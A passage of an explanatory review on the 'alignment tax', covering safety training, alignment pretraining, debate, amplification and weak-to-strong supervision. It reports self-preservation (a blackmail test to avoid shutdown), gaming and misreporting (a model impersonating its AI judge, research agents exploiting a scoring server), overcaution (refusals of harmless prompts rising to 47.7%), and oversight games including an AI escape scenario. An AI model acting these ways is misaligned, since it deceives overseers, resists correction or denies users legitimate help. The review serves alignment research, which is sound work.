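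Huang and colleagues took s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with one of two sets of safe responses. DirectRefusal responses contain a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while SafeChain responses contain long reasoning about the request before the answer. DirectRefusal cut harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy in mathematics and science fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the model had scored before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time.

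Huang and colleagues also found that a DeepSeek reasoning model lost only about one point on a science test after training on SafeChain, whose responses came from a larger DeepSeek model. They guessed that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would have written anyway.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the safety data in its own style before they trained it on that data. With DirectRefusal, average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.7% after training on the rewritten data, compared with 18.5% after training on the original. The model was almost as safe, giving safe answers to 96.3% of harmful prompts, compared with 99.5% with the original data. They also found that as few as ten examples could make a model refuse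 effectively, which suggests that it could already identify harmful requests. Much of the accuracy loss with the original data probably came from training the model on a style unlike its own.

In *ThinkSafe* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues went further and had each model produce its own safety data. They told the model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, recorded its reasoning, and discarded any response that a separate safety checker rejected. They then trained the model to respond that way without being told. The 0.6-billion-parameter model lost about one point of reasoning accuracy, compared with up to five when trained on other safety data. The 4-billion-parameter model lost almost no accuracy even with the other data, and some methods raised its score slightly. This resembles Anthropic's finding about size, but the larger model was also safer before the training, so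 it had less to learn. The smaller model became only partly safer, as it still gave harmful answers to 40% of the prompts in one test, down from 68%.

The most direct attempt to remove the tax is by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*. At each step of training, they calculate the direction in which the model's parameters should move to improve safety, *g*ₛ, and the direction that would improve reasoning, *g*ᵣ. If the two conflict, so that their inner product ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ is negative, they replace the safety direction with

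*g*ₛ − (⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) *g*ᵣ.

This removes the part of the safety update that would worsen reasoning and leaves the rest. To a first approximation, safety training then can't reduce performance on the reasoning data, but small errors can build up over many steps. In practice, a 7-billion-parameter model lost less than a point of general ability, and a 14-billion-parameter model gained half a point.

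The safety training that reduced the loss in reasoning also made the model refuse more harmless prompts. Sun and colleagues tested prompts that look harmful but aren't. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of them, and the safety-trained one refused 47.7%. Extra training on harmless prompts brought this down to 22.3%. Matching safety scores suggest that the reported reasoning results came from the model that refused 47.7%. Mathematics tests don't measure these refusals, which would affect customers with legitimate questions.

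The averages below come from different sets of tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Study | Model | Safety training | Average score before (%) | Average score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 |
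| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, rewritten by the model | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | SafeChain | 45.0 | 39.9 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Model's own data | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | SafeChain | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion parameters | SAVeR² | 65.5 | 64.8 |
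| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 14 billion parameters | SAVeR² | 73.4 | 73.8 |

A large loss in one of these experiments may therefore be due to a crude method. For misuse training, better data and algorithms removed most of the damage to reasoning within about 20 months.

### Teaching alignment before the final training

Other researchers have tried to influence how a model behaves when it could deceive people, seek power or avoid being shut down, which is closer to alignment proper. They add documents about well-behaved AI systems to the model's initial training text.

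In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the training text was synthetic articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. Each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, while the one trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered the rate only to 31%. The benefit of the good examples lasted through later training as an assistant.

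Adding the documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points, from the ordinary model's 49%. Adding them only in the last 1% of the initial training lowered it by two points and kept most of the benefit. Each full run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip, so Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat the runs to see how much of the difference was due to chance.

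OpenAI then added the same documents to a much stronger model, similar to its o4-mini, between pretraining and reasoning training, and reported the results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The documents made no significant difference to the model's general abilities, so the alignment tax was close to zero. They improved its answers to Tice and colleagues' questions, but in the tests that mattered most, realistic ones where it acted as an agent, it behaved no better on average than a model without them.

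Anthropic had more success with different material. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude on documents about the constitution that sets out how it should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a fictional test where Claude could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. In related experiments, improvements from documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

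Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude on conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the test. They have applied their techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so any loss of ability must be small enough for a leading developer to accept. Anthropic also reports that AI agents can find ways to fix alignment failures without reducing capability.

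Training on cheap documents may not be enough if later training favours different behaviour. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught models with up to 110 billion parameters to assign ships to trading routes. They first trained some models on 190 million tokens about a charter requiring them to share work fairly, whatever the cost. They then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew gave the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. That fell to 13% when the researchers changed 2% of the examples to favour the cheapest crew.

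The setting was fictional and simple, and Baines and colleagues expect leading companies to have better methods. Their result is compatible with Anthropic's, because Kutasov and colleagues followed the documents with reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour. They say developers must also make sure rewards throughout training agree with the constitution. If a few conflicting examples can undo the documents, checking the rest of the training data could cost far more than writing them.

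### When people can no longer judge the result

Customers could tell that InstructGPT was more helpful, and a program can check whether an answer in mathematics is right. But for some of the most important work superhuman AI does, neither customers nor programs will be able to judge the result. Suppose a government asks two AI systems for a 20-year plan for its electricity grid. One checks its assumptions, finds a serious problem it can't resolve and reports it. The other produces a confident plan that has the same problem but doesn't mention it. If the officials can't find the problem, they may well prefer the second plan, which will probably also have cost less to produce.

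Training on the officials' preferences would then reward systems for looking good. The honest system would seem less capable and cost more to run, even though the officials would have chosen it if they had understood both plans. The alignment tax would change from negative to positive while customers still wanted the same things.

Something similar already happens when developers train a model too hard against an imperfect reward model. The reward model's scores keep rising after the answers have started to get worse. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that using a larger reward model reduces this problem, but making the trained model larger does not. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, works much like stopping the training early. These findings concern ordinary models, so we can't use them to predict how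 severe the problem will be for superhuman ones. But they suggest that making a model more capable won't by itself make up for a poor judge.

Asking the model about its principles may not help either. After the small change to their training examples, Baines and colleagues' charter-trained models mostly ignored the charter when assigning ships, but in conversation they still endorsed it about as often as the models that followed it.

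Someone who expects a negative tax could reply that reliability stays valuable at any level of ability. A company that lets an AI run its factories will lose money if the AI lies about the state of the machines, and it can lose more as it hands over more control. The company can notice that production has stopped without understanding every decision the AI makes. Airlines buy engines that few of their managers could design, and they rely on inspectors, insurers and long records of safe flight. Buyers of superhuman AI could do the same, and developers would compete to earn their trust.

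This is a good reason to expect demand for alignment to continue wherever failures show up soon enough for customers to switch suppliers. The reason is weaker for an AI that behaves perfectly until nobody can stop it, because its record would look as good as an aligned system's. Buyers also want AI that is reliable for them, and a firm that wants to mislead its regulator gains nothing from an AI that refuses to help. The market may therefore reward goal alignment while value alignment still carries a tax. For work that people can't check, the sign of the tax depends on whether developers can expose hidden faults and how much that costs.

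## Could proposed alignment methods match the unaligned alternative?

Christiano asks researchers for methods with almost no alignment tax. He argues that a developer can always avoid building dangerous AI by building something less useful, such as a spreadsheet, so the only question is how much usefulness it has to give up. Ideally, an aligned system would be as capable and efficient as the best AI anyone could build. Aligning it would take little extra data or computing, need no special engineering for each new use, and leave developers free to use whatever techniques they like. He counts a method as a success if the share of resources used for alignment falls towards zero as systems become more powerful, even if the total rises. For example, a developer that spends $10 million of a $100 million project on alignment, and later $100 million of a $10 billion project, has cut the share from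 10% to 1%.

Christiano's main reason is competition. If alignment makes systems much less efficient, the developers who accept the greatest risk of catastrophe will have the most efficient systems, and no developer can change that alone. Governments could require every developer to align its systems, but such rules would be hard to enforce at home, and a less careful country could overtake one that held back its own industry. He expects society to accept some loss of efficiency, but a larger loss will be harder to agree on.

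Christiano also thinks a strict standard protects researchers from wishful thinking. They can usually tell whether a method is roughly competitive, but they find it very hard to estimate how far an uncompetitive one falls short, and easy to assume the gap will be tolerable. He concedes the standard may be impossible to meet, and Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, doubts anyone will meet it.

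### Competitive in what sense?

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. The first is whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the system without losing that lead entirely. The second is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps this division but calls training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness".

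Hubinger's test for training is easier to pass than Christiano's, because it lets a developer use up most of its lead. A method that takes ten extra months would pass if the company using it were a year ahead, but fail if the company were three months ahead.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes performance, cost and date. Cost covers both building and running a system, and date is how soon it can be ready. Which of these matters most depends on how AI develops. If the first system to reach some level of ability can improve itself so quickly that its owners gain control of the future, a rival that is twice as capable and half the price will lose if it arrives 100 days later. If AI takes over the economy gradually over several decades, a delay hardly matters, and the designs with the best combination of price and ability will win. In a long political struggle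 between a few powerful factions, each side needs the best AI advisers it can get and will pay a high price for them.

A comment on the LessWrong copy of *three kinds of competitiveness* objects that developers can usually trade performance against cost, so the two form a single measure. Leike relied on the same trade to convert lost test points into extra computing, but developers can't make that trade when nobody can tell which answer is best.

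### Amplification

In iterated amplification, a person answers questions with help from a model. For example, to decide whether a hospital should buy a new scanner, the person might ask the model what the scanner costs, how many patients need it and how often it breaks down, then combine the answers. Researchers train the model to give the person's final answer directly. The person then uses the improved model to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Hubinger explains that with unlimited training, the model would imitate an enormous tree of people consulting one another.

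Retraining avoids most of the model calls that such a tree would need. Suppose each person asks ten questions and the problem must be broken down four times. Answering it with the full tree would take 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 calls. If researchers retrain the model after each level, the person makes only ten calls per training example, and the finished model needs no helpers. The overhead moves into training, where each further level of difficulty requires another round with new examples. Copying mistakes can also pass from one round to the next. Hubinger notes that the method can be competitive only if the model learns to compress the tree's work considerably.

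Each training example requires a person to do the task, which takes more effort than rating someone else's answer. The model can sometimes stand in for the person, for instance when it is confident. But in Hubinger's version, a person, helped by an earlier model, must also inspect each new model for deception before that model becomes the next helper. Training stalls if models rarely pass this inspection.

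Amplification's performance is limited by what people can break into easier parts. If some problems require a flash of insight that no tree of people can reproduce, amplification won't solve them. Hubinger expected imitation to be competitive for general decision-making but not for fine motor control. Kokotajlo thought amplification could be ready reasonably soon but would do worse on cost and performance. He didn't think this would matter much if AI can improve itself rapidly, since the system would only have to be good enough to start that process.

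### Reward modelling with AI help

In recursive reward modelling, people judge work instead of doing it. A person reviewing the design of a chemical plant might have one AI check the calculations and another look up the safety rules. Researchers use these judgments to train a new AI, as in RLHF, and the new AI can then help people judge harder work.

Hubinger says judgments are easier to collect than demonstrations and can be more reliable. Each judgment still requires calls to the helpers, which need their own training and human judgments. A task that takes several layers of help to evaluate therefore takes more work to supervise than one a person can check directly.

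The performance limit is higher than for amplification, because an AI trained on rewards can find ideas no person would have had and learn long-term strategies. This freedom also makes it less safe. If the helpers have different preferences about the final result, they might compete to influence it, which would make the system less aligned and less useful.

A developer can save human time by letting an AI do all the judging, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell while its rewards kept rising. It had learned to write comments impersonating the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost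 all its answers contained them. The researchers could see the decline only because they knew the correct answers, so a developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

### Debate

In debate, one AI proposes an answer, another argues against it, and a human judge decides who is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, until the two disagree only about which version of a library the company's computers use. The judge can check that without understanding the rest of the program.

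Debate needs at least one extra model call per answer during training, and more if the debaters reply to each other. Hubinger compares it to self-play, in which AI systems mastered Go by competing against copies of themselves. But a program can score a game of Go, while a person has to judge a debate, so debaters get far less practice for the same money. A model that predicts the judge's decisions would remove this limit, but the debaters might learn to exploit its errors. After training, the developer could use the first debater's answer alone, at no extra running cost, or keep the opponent as a check.

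The quality of the judging could limit performance. If some true positions are harder to defend than false ones, for example because the argument has many parts, the debaters will learn to give the answer that wins, even if it is false.

### What the theorems prove

Theorists model debate as a long computation that sometimes calls on human judgment. The original 2018 proposal put no limit on the debaters' computing power, so an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this problem for arguments that a person could check by reading every step, given enough time.

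In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out all *T* steps of the argument, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than the task itself. The number of human judgments stays constant no matter how long the argument is. Both results hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

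People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow human judgment to vary. Suppose an AI is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and Alice excludes a study because she predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the researcher asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of judgments is proportional to *K*², where *K* measures how much a small shift in human opinion can change the conclusion. The number of judgments therefore doesn't grow with the length of the argument unless *K* does.

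A constant number of human judgments can still be huge. When *K* = 1, the published protocol requires the judge to estimate the disputed probability to within 1/600. By the protocol's formula, settling one dispute then takes about 20 million human judgments. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical version could accept less certainty, but the theorem doesn't show that the number of judgments would be manageable.

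The proof also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions. A clever debater could exploit those errors.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) later proved that the judge can decide a debate about a computation of *s* simple logical operations by reading only log₂ *s* + 3 bits of it, or 23 bits for about a million operations. Alice still has to write down the result of every operation, and the proof assumes that both debaters are all-powerful. The result therefore limits how much time the judge spends but not how much computation the debate requires.

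### Arguments that nobody can refute

Writing out every step takes a lot of work, so debaters would prefer to break a claim into parts and argue only about the disputed ones. A dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a very large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says no range contains a factor. Bob can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor might take longer than the age of the universe. He doesn't know which range to challenge, so he loses even though he is right.

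In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates the probability that each part of Alice's argument is true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten ranges hides a factor, Bob could give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't exploit his uncertainty.

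Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average with computing effort comparable to Alice's. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem. Their efforts can still differ greatly, because the bound on Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of parts at each step. Going from two parts to five multiplies the bound by 1,280.

An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every part of her argument correctly and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is a fixed number. Suppose Alice claims that most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. Then *ρ* is 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. For a chain of claims that must all be true, *ρ*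 equals the number of claims.

Low stability can greatly increase Bob's work. If wrong answers must be rare, the bound on his work includes the factor *ρ*^(2(*d* + 1)), where *d* is the number of times the argument is broken down. When *d* = 10, this factor is 1 if *ρ* = 1 and about 4 million if *ρ* = 2. These are upper bounds, and a better method might need much less work, but the current protocol saves work over checking the whole argument only when the argument is very stable.

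The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. This keeps it safe but limits its performance. A competitor that trusts its AI without such checks could use these correct arguments, as well as the false ones.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models and that one of them must tell the truth. They propose protocols in which the judge spot-checks the work of a single AI. These would save the compute an opponent uses, but they work only for some tasks, such as those whose result would stay the same if a small share of the human judgments were wrong. In the most efficient version, the number of judgments needed is proportional to 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the share of judgments that can be wrong without changing the result. A result that tolerates errors in 1% of judgments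 therefore needs ten times as many judgments as one that tolerates errors in 10%.

### How oversight changes with the skill gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. In these games, a judge decides between two debaters, villagers look for a hidden killer (the party game Mafia), a reviewer looks for malicious code, or a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis. The paper measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on a website where people compare chatbots. A 400-point gap predicts that people will prefer the stronger model about ten times out of 11.

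At that gap, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in finding malicious code and 9.4% in the escape game. The debate figure is not much better than the others in practice, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so if two stages each work 80% of the time, both work only 64% of the time. Smaller gaps between models can still make up for this, especially in games where the overseer gains more from general ability than its opponent does. But someone has to train and check the model at each stage, so using smaller steps to gain reliability takes more time and computing.

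The games are simple, and the models misbehaved only because the researchers told them to, so the percentages are a poor guide to the chance of controlling a real superhuman system. It is more informative that success generally fell in all four games as the gap widened.

### Experiments with debate in 2026

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker models to judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. For three of five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference for the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct answer and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument had no measurable effect, so a single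 critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

That experiment used models that hadn't been trained to debate. Kenton and colleagues trained theirs to debate, and the model's accuracy on mathematics reached 74.7% and stayed near that peak. Training with an AI judge alone peaked at 72.6%, and training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore carries a performance tax of 2.6 points if the developer has the correct answers to train on, and a negative tax of 2.1 points if the alternative is an AI judge alone.

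Debate was slower to train in either case. Only half of each batch of training examples taught the model to solve problems, and the rest taught it to criticise. The researchers also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. They limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words because the critic otherwise won almost every debate by writing at length, which persuaded the judge. But a short critique may be too short to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers made the judge weaker, a single critique protected it less well, and adding a rebuttal restored much of that protection. This suggests that the alignment tax will rise as the gap between judge and debaters widens.

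*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. About half of them started with a false belief, by design. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser didn't help. The best method for groups, a vote weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But each question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%, and even the groups were wrong about a third of the time.

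AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% in one test, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, and most other settings showed no comparable gain. If this pattern holds, developers can't always cut costs by replacing human judges with weaker models. Using groups of people would multiply the human time each judgment takes.

### From theory to practice

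A method is competitive in theory if its cost grows no faster than the unaligned baseline's, but it can still be several times more expensive. If a developer kept Elasky and colleagues' single critique in its finished product, and used models of equal size to answer, criticise and judge, each answer would take three model calls instead of one, a tax of 200% by Leike's measure. Leike expected companies to tolerate far higher costs in their own alignment research than in products, so this method could be affordable for research but too expensive for a product. Using the critic and the judge only in training would remove the extra running cost.

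There is less evidence about work with no clear standard of success. The main experiments used mathematics, programming, puzzles and factual questions because researchers could check the answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that where answers are subjective, an AI judge may be much worse at telling sound reasoning from persuasive writing. Weak-to-strong training relies on a strong model generalising well from a weaker model's judgments, and researchers also need correct answers to measure how well it works.

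In January 2026, Leike reported that his team had made little progress on such hard fuzzy tasks, which is consistent with later results. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested leading models on pairs of proposed machine-learning experiments that differed only by one deliberate flaw. The models often failed to choose the sound proposal, and their answers depended on which one came first. They favoured detailed and conventional designs even when those features contained the flaw. Models will probably do worse on real proposals, which can have several weaknesses and come with no corrected copy for comparison.

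Leike doesn't think poor research judgment has to prevent AI from doing alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved*, he suggests letting models try many ideas, including ones a researcher with better judgment would reject, and then repeating the most interesting experiments many times. In effect, developers would use more compute to make up for the models' poor judgment. Leike adds that decisions requiring research taste take up only a small part of his team's time.

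A reader replied that repetition won't expose mistakes that every copy of a model makes. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. The reader also thought that fuzzy judgments run through all research, down to which results to plot, so nobody can isolate and check them. Carro and colleagues found some support for the first worry. When panels of similar judges discussed a question, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. In more varied panels, the pattern reversed. A developer that wanted this protection would have to pay for several different models, perhaps including some from its competitors.

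## How much ability is lost when a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model?

Debate and similar methods try to give a model better judgments to learn from, whereas weak-to-strong training uses poor judgments and relies on the stronger model to learn the intended behavior anyway. Burns, Izmailov, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for humans supervising superhuman AI.

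The experiment uses a small model, a large model and a task with known answers, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. Researchers train the small model on correct answers and then have it label new reviews, some of which it gets wrong. They train the large model, known as the student, on these labels. They also train a second copy of the large model on correct labels. The second copy's score is the ceiling, which shows what the large model can do with good supervision.

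The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three scores:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

If the small supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 10/20, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, while a PGR of 1 means the bad labels did not lower the student's score at all.

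A student that learned the weak supervisor's labels perfectly would copy every mistake and end with a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues hoped for a higher score because a large pretrained model has already learned a lot about most tasks. A model trained on millions of reviews can probably distinguish praise from complaint, so it only needs the labels to identify which distinction the researchers want.

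### Converting PGR into computing power

Leike converted lost test points into the extra compute needed to regain them. We can similarly ask how small a model trained on correct labels could be and still match the student.

As an illustration, suppose that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so that every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. The student then matches a correctly trained model that used (strong compute / weak compute)^PGR times the weak model's compute. Dividing the compute the developer actually paid for by this amount gives

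tax factor = (strong compute / weak compute)^(1 − PGR).

If the strong model used 10,000 times as much compute as the weak one, a PGR of 0.5 means it performs only as well as a model that used 100 times less compute. With a PGR of 0.97, the factor is about 1.3.

Recovering the lost performance could take much more compute than this factor of 100 suggests, because a larger student is also further ahead of its supervisor. If the PGR stayed at 0.5, a student would need 10,000 times the strong model's compute to reach the original ceiling.

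The assumption of a straight line often fails, since test scores tend to flatten as they approach the maximum. Suppose correctly trained models score 60, 75, 78, 79 and 80 as compute rises tenfold each time. A student that scores 75 has a PGR of 0.75, and the formula gives a tenfold tax. But a correctly trained model with a thousandth of the student's compute also scores 75, so the true tax is a thousandfold. If an ability appears only in very large models, the formula overstates the tax instead. The formula is also unreliable when the two models differ in more than compute, such as in the quality of their training data.

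### OpenAI's results in 2023

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task.

The students did best on 22 sets of questions about language, ethics and common sense. PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and it often passed 0.5 for the largest students. The researchers then added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Over a ten-million-fold gap, the formula gives a tax factor of roughly 180,000 before the change and 25 after it. Burns and colleagues reported that GPT-4, supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2,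 performed about as well as GPT-3.5.

Weak supervision worked less well on chess puzzles. The PGR could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest supervisors. It also fell as students grew, and their accuracy levelled off, so spending more on a larger student gained almost nothing. Training a chain of models, each supervised by the next smaller one, kept accuracy rising. This method helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all on the remaining task.

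The closest of the three tasks to real alignment work was training a reward model for RLHF on ChatGPT conversations, and it had the worst results. The PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the models were fairly close in size. With a 10,000-fold gap, a PGR of 0.1 corresponds to a tax factor of about 4,000. First training the student on the conversations without the ratings raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, and described their methods as proofs of concept.

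Longer training often reduced the student's accuracy. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy rose at first and then fell as the student began to copy its supervisor's errors. More labels may not help either. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments on language models in which adding labels from a weaker supervisor eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

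### Replications and better labels

EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that were hard enough to show a difference. Most attempts to improve on plain training failed, including relabelling the data with the student's own predictions and discarding suspicious labels. The confidence term did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was small enough to be due to chance. This doesn't contradict Burns and colleagues, who also saw little benefit from the term at this size.

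Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, had more success at discarding bad labels. They trained a small network to read the weak model's internal activity and estimate whether each of its answers was correct. They then trained the student only on the answers the network scored as most likely to be correct. In six of eight pairs of models, the student did at least as well on general-knowledge questions as one trained on correct labels. In mathematics, students improved about 90% as much as they would have with correct labels. The extra computing was negligible, because the weak model has to produce the labels anyway.

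The small network had to learn from questions with known answers. These could come from a different, easier test, but they had to have the same format. A network trained on multiple-choice questions was much less useful for chess. A developer could use this method where people can grade easy versions of a task. It would help less with research plans or long-term strategy, where people may misjudge even the easy cases.

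Training reward models with weak supervision remains difficult. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students on a weak model's preferences in one dataset and tested them on others meant to measure the same quality, such as helpfulness. Students that did well on the original dataset often lost much of their advantage on the others. Penalising changes to the student's internal representations during training reduced the problem. Even so, one student beat its supervisor by 0.33 percentage points on familiar data but fell 2.61 points below it on another dataset, a failure that a developer testing only on familiar data would have missed.

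### Nine AI agents work on the problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, again including Leike, tested whether AI agents could find better methods by themselves. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, open models with half a billion and four billion parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, similar to the reward modelling that had produced poor results in 2023.

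Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours. Each agent could train models, read the others' findings on a shared forum and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Their best method reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

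In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as looking inside the student model or reweighting the data. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the researchers' score. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps also held the agents back.

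One method, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. It gave more weight to labels that matched this pattern, then adjusted the student to make the same judgment regardless of the order of the replies. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how often the supervisor was wrong on different kinds of examples and corrected the labels accordingly. Both methods get much of their information from the student, which is why the trained student can outperform the supervisor by so much.

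EleutherAI uses a rule of thumb that training compute grows with the square of a model's size. By that rule, the student had about 64 times the supervisor's compute, and the improvement from 0.23 to 0.97 would cut the tax factor from about 25 to 1.1. This conversion is very rough because the two models come from different generations.

The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so the test set worked as a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The best score from many attempts is usually partly due to luck. The comparison with the two researchers was also uneven, because they tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones.

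Some agents also exploited the scoring. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. In coding, where the student was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the program and used the result. Others trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best and built the next one from it. Some extracted correct answers from the server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. The team had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new exploits. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

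### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The researchers applied two of the agents' methods for chat preferences to mathematics and coding, changing only the settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice what the researchers' own tuning had achieved there. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. It relied on the student's initial guesses, which were much poorer for code.

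Wen and colleagues then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's training systems and data on which replies people found helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

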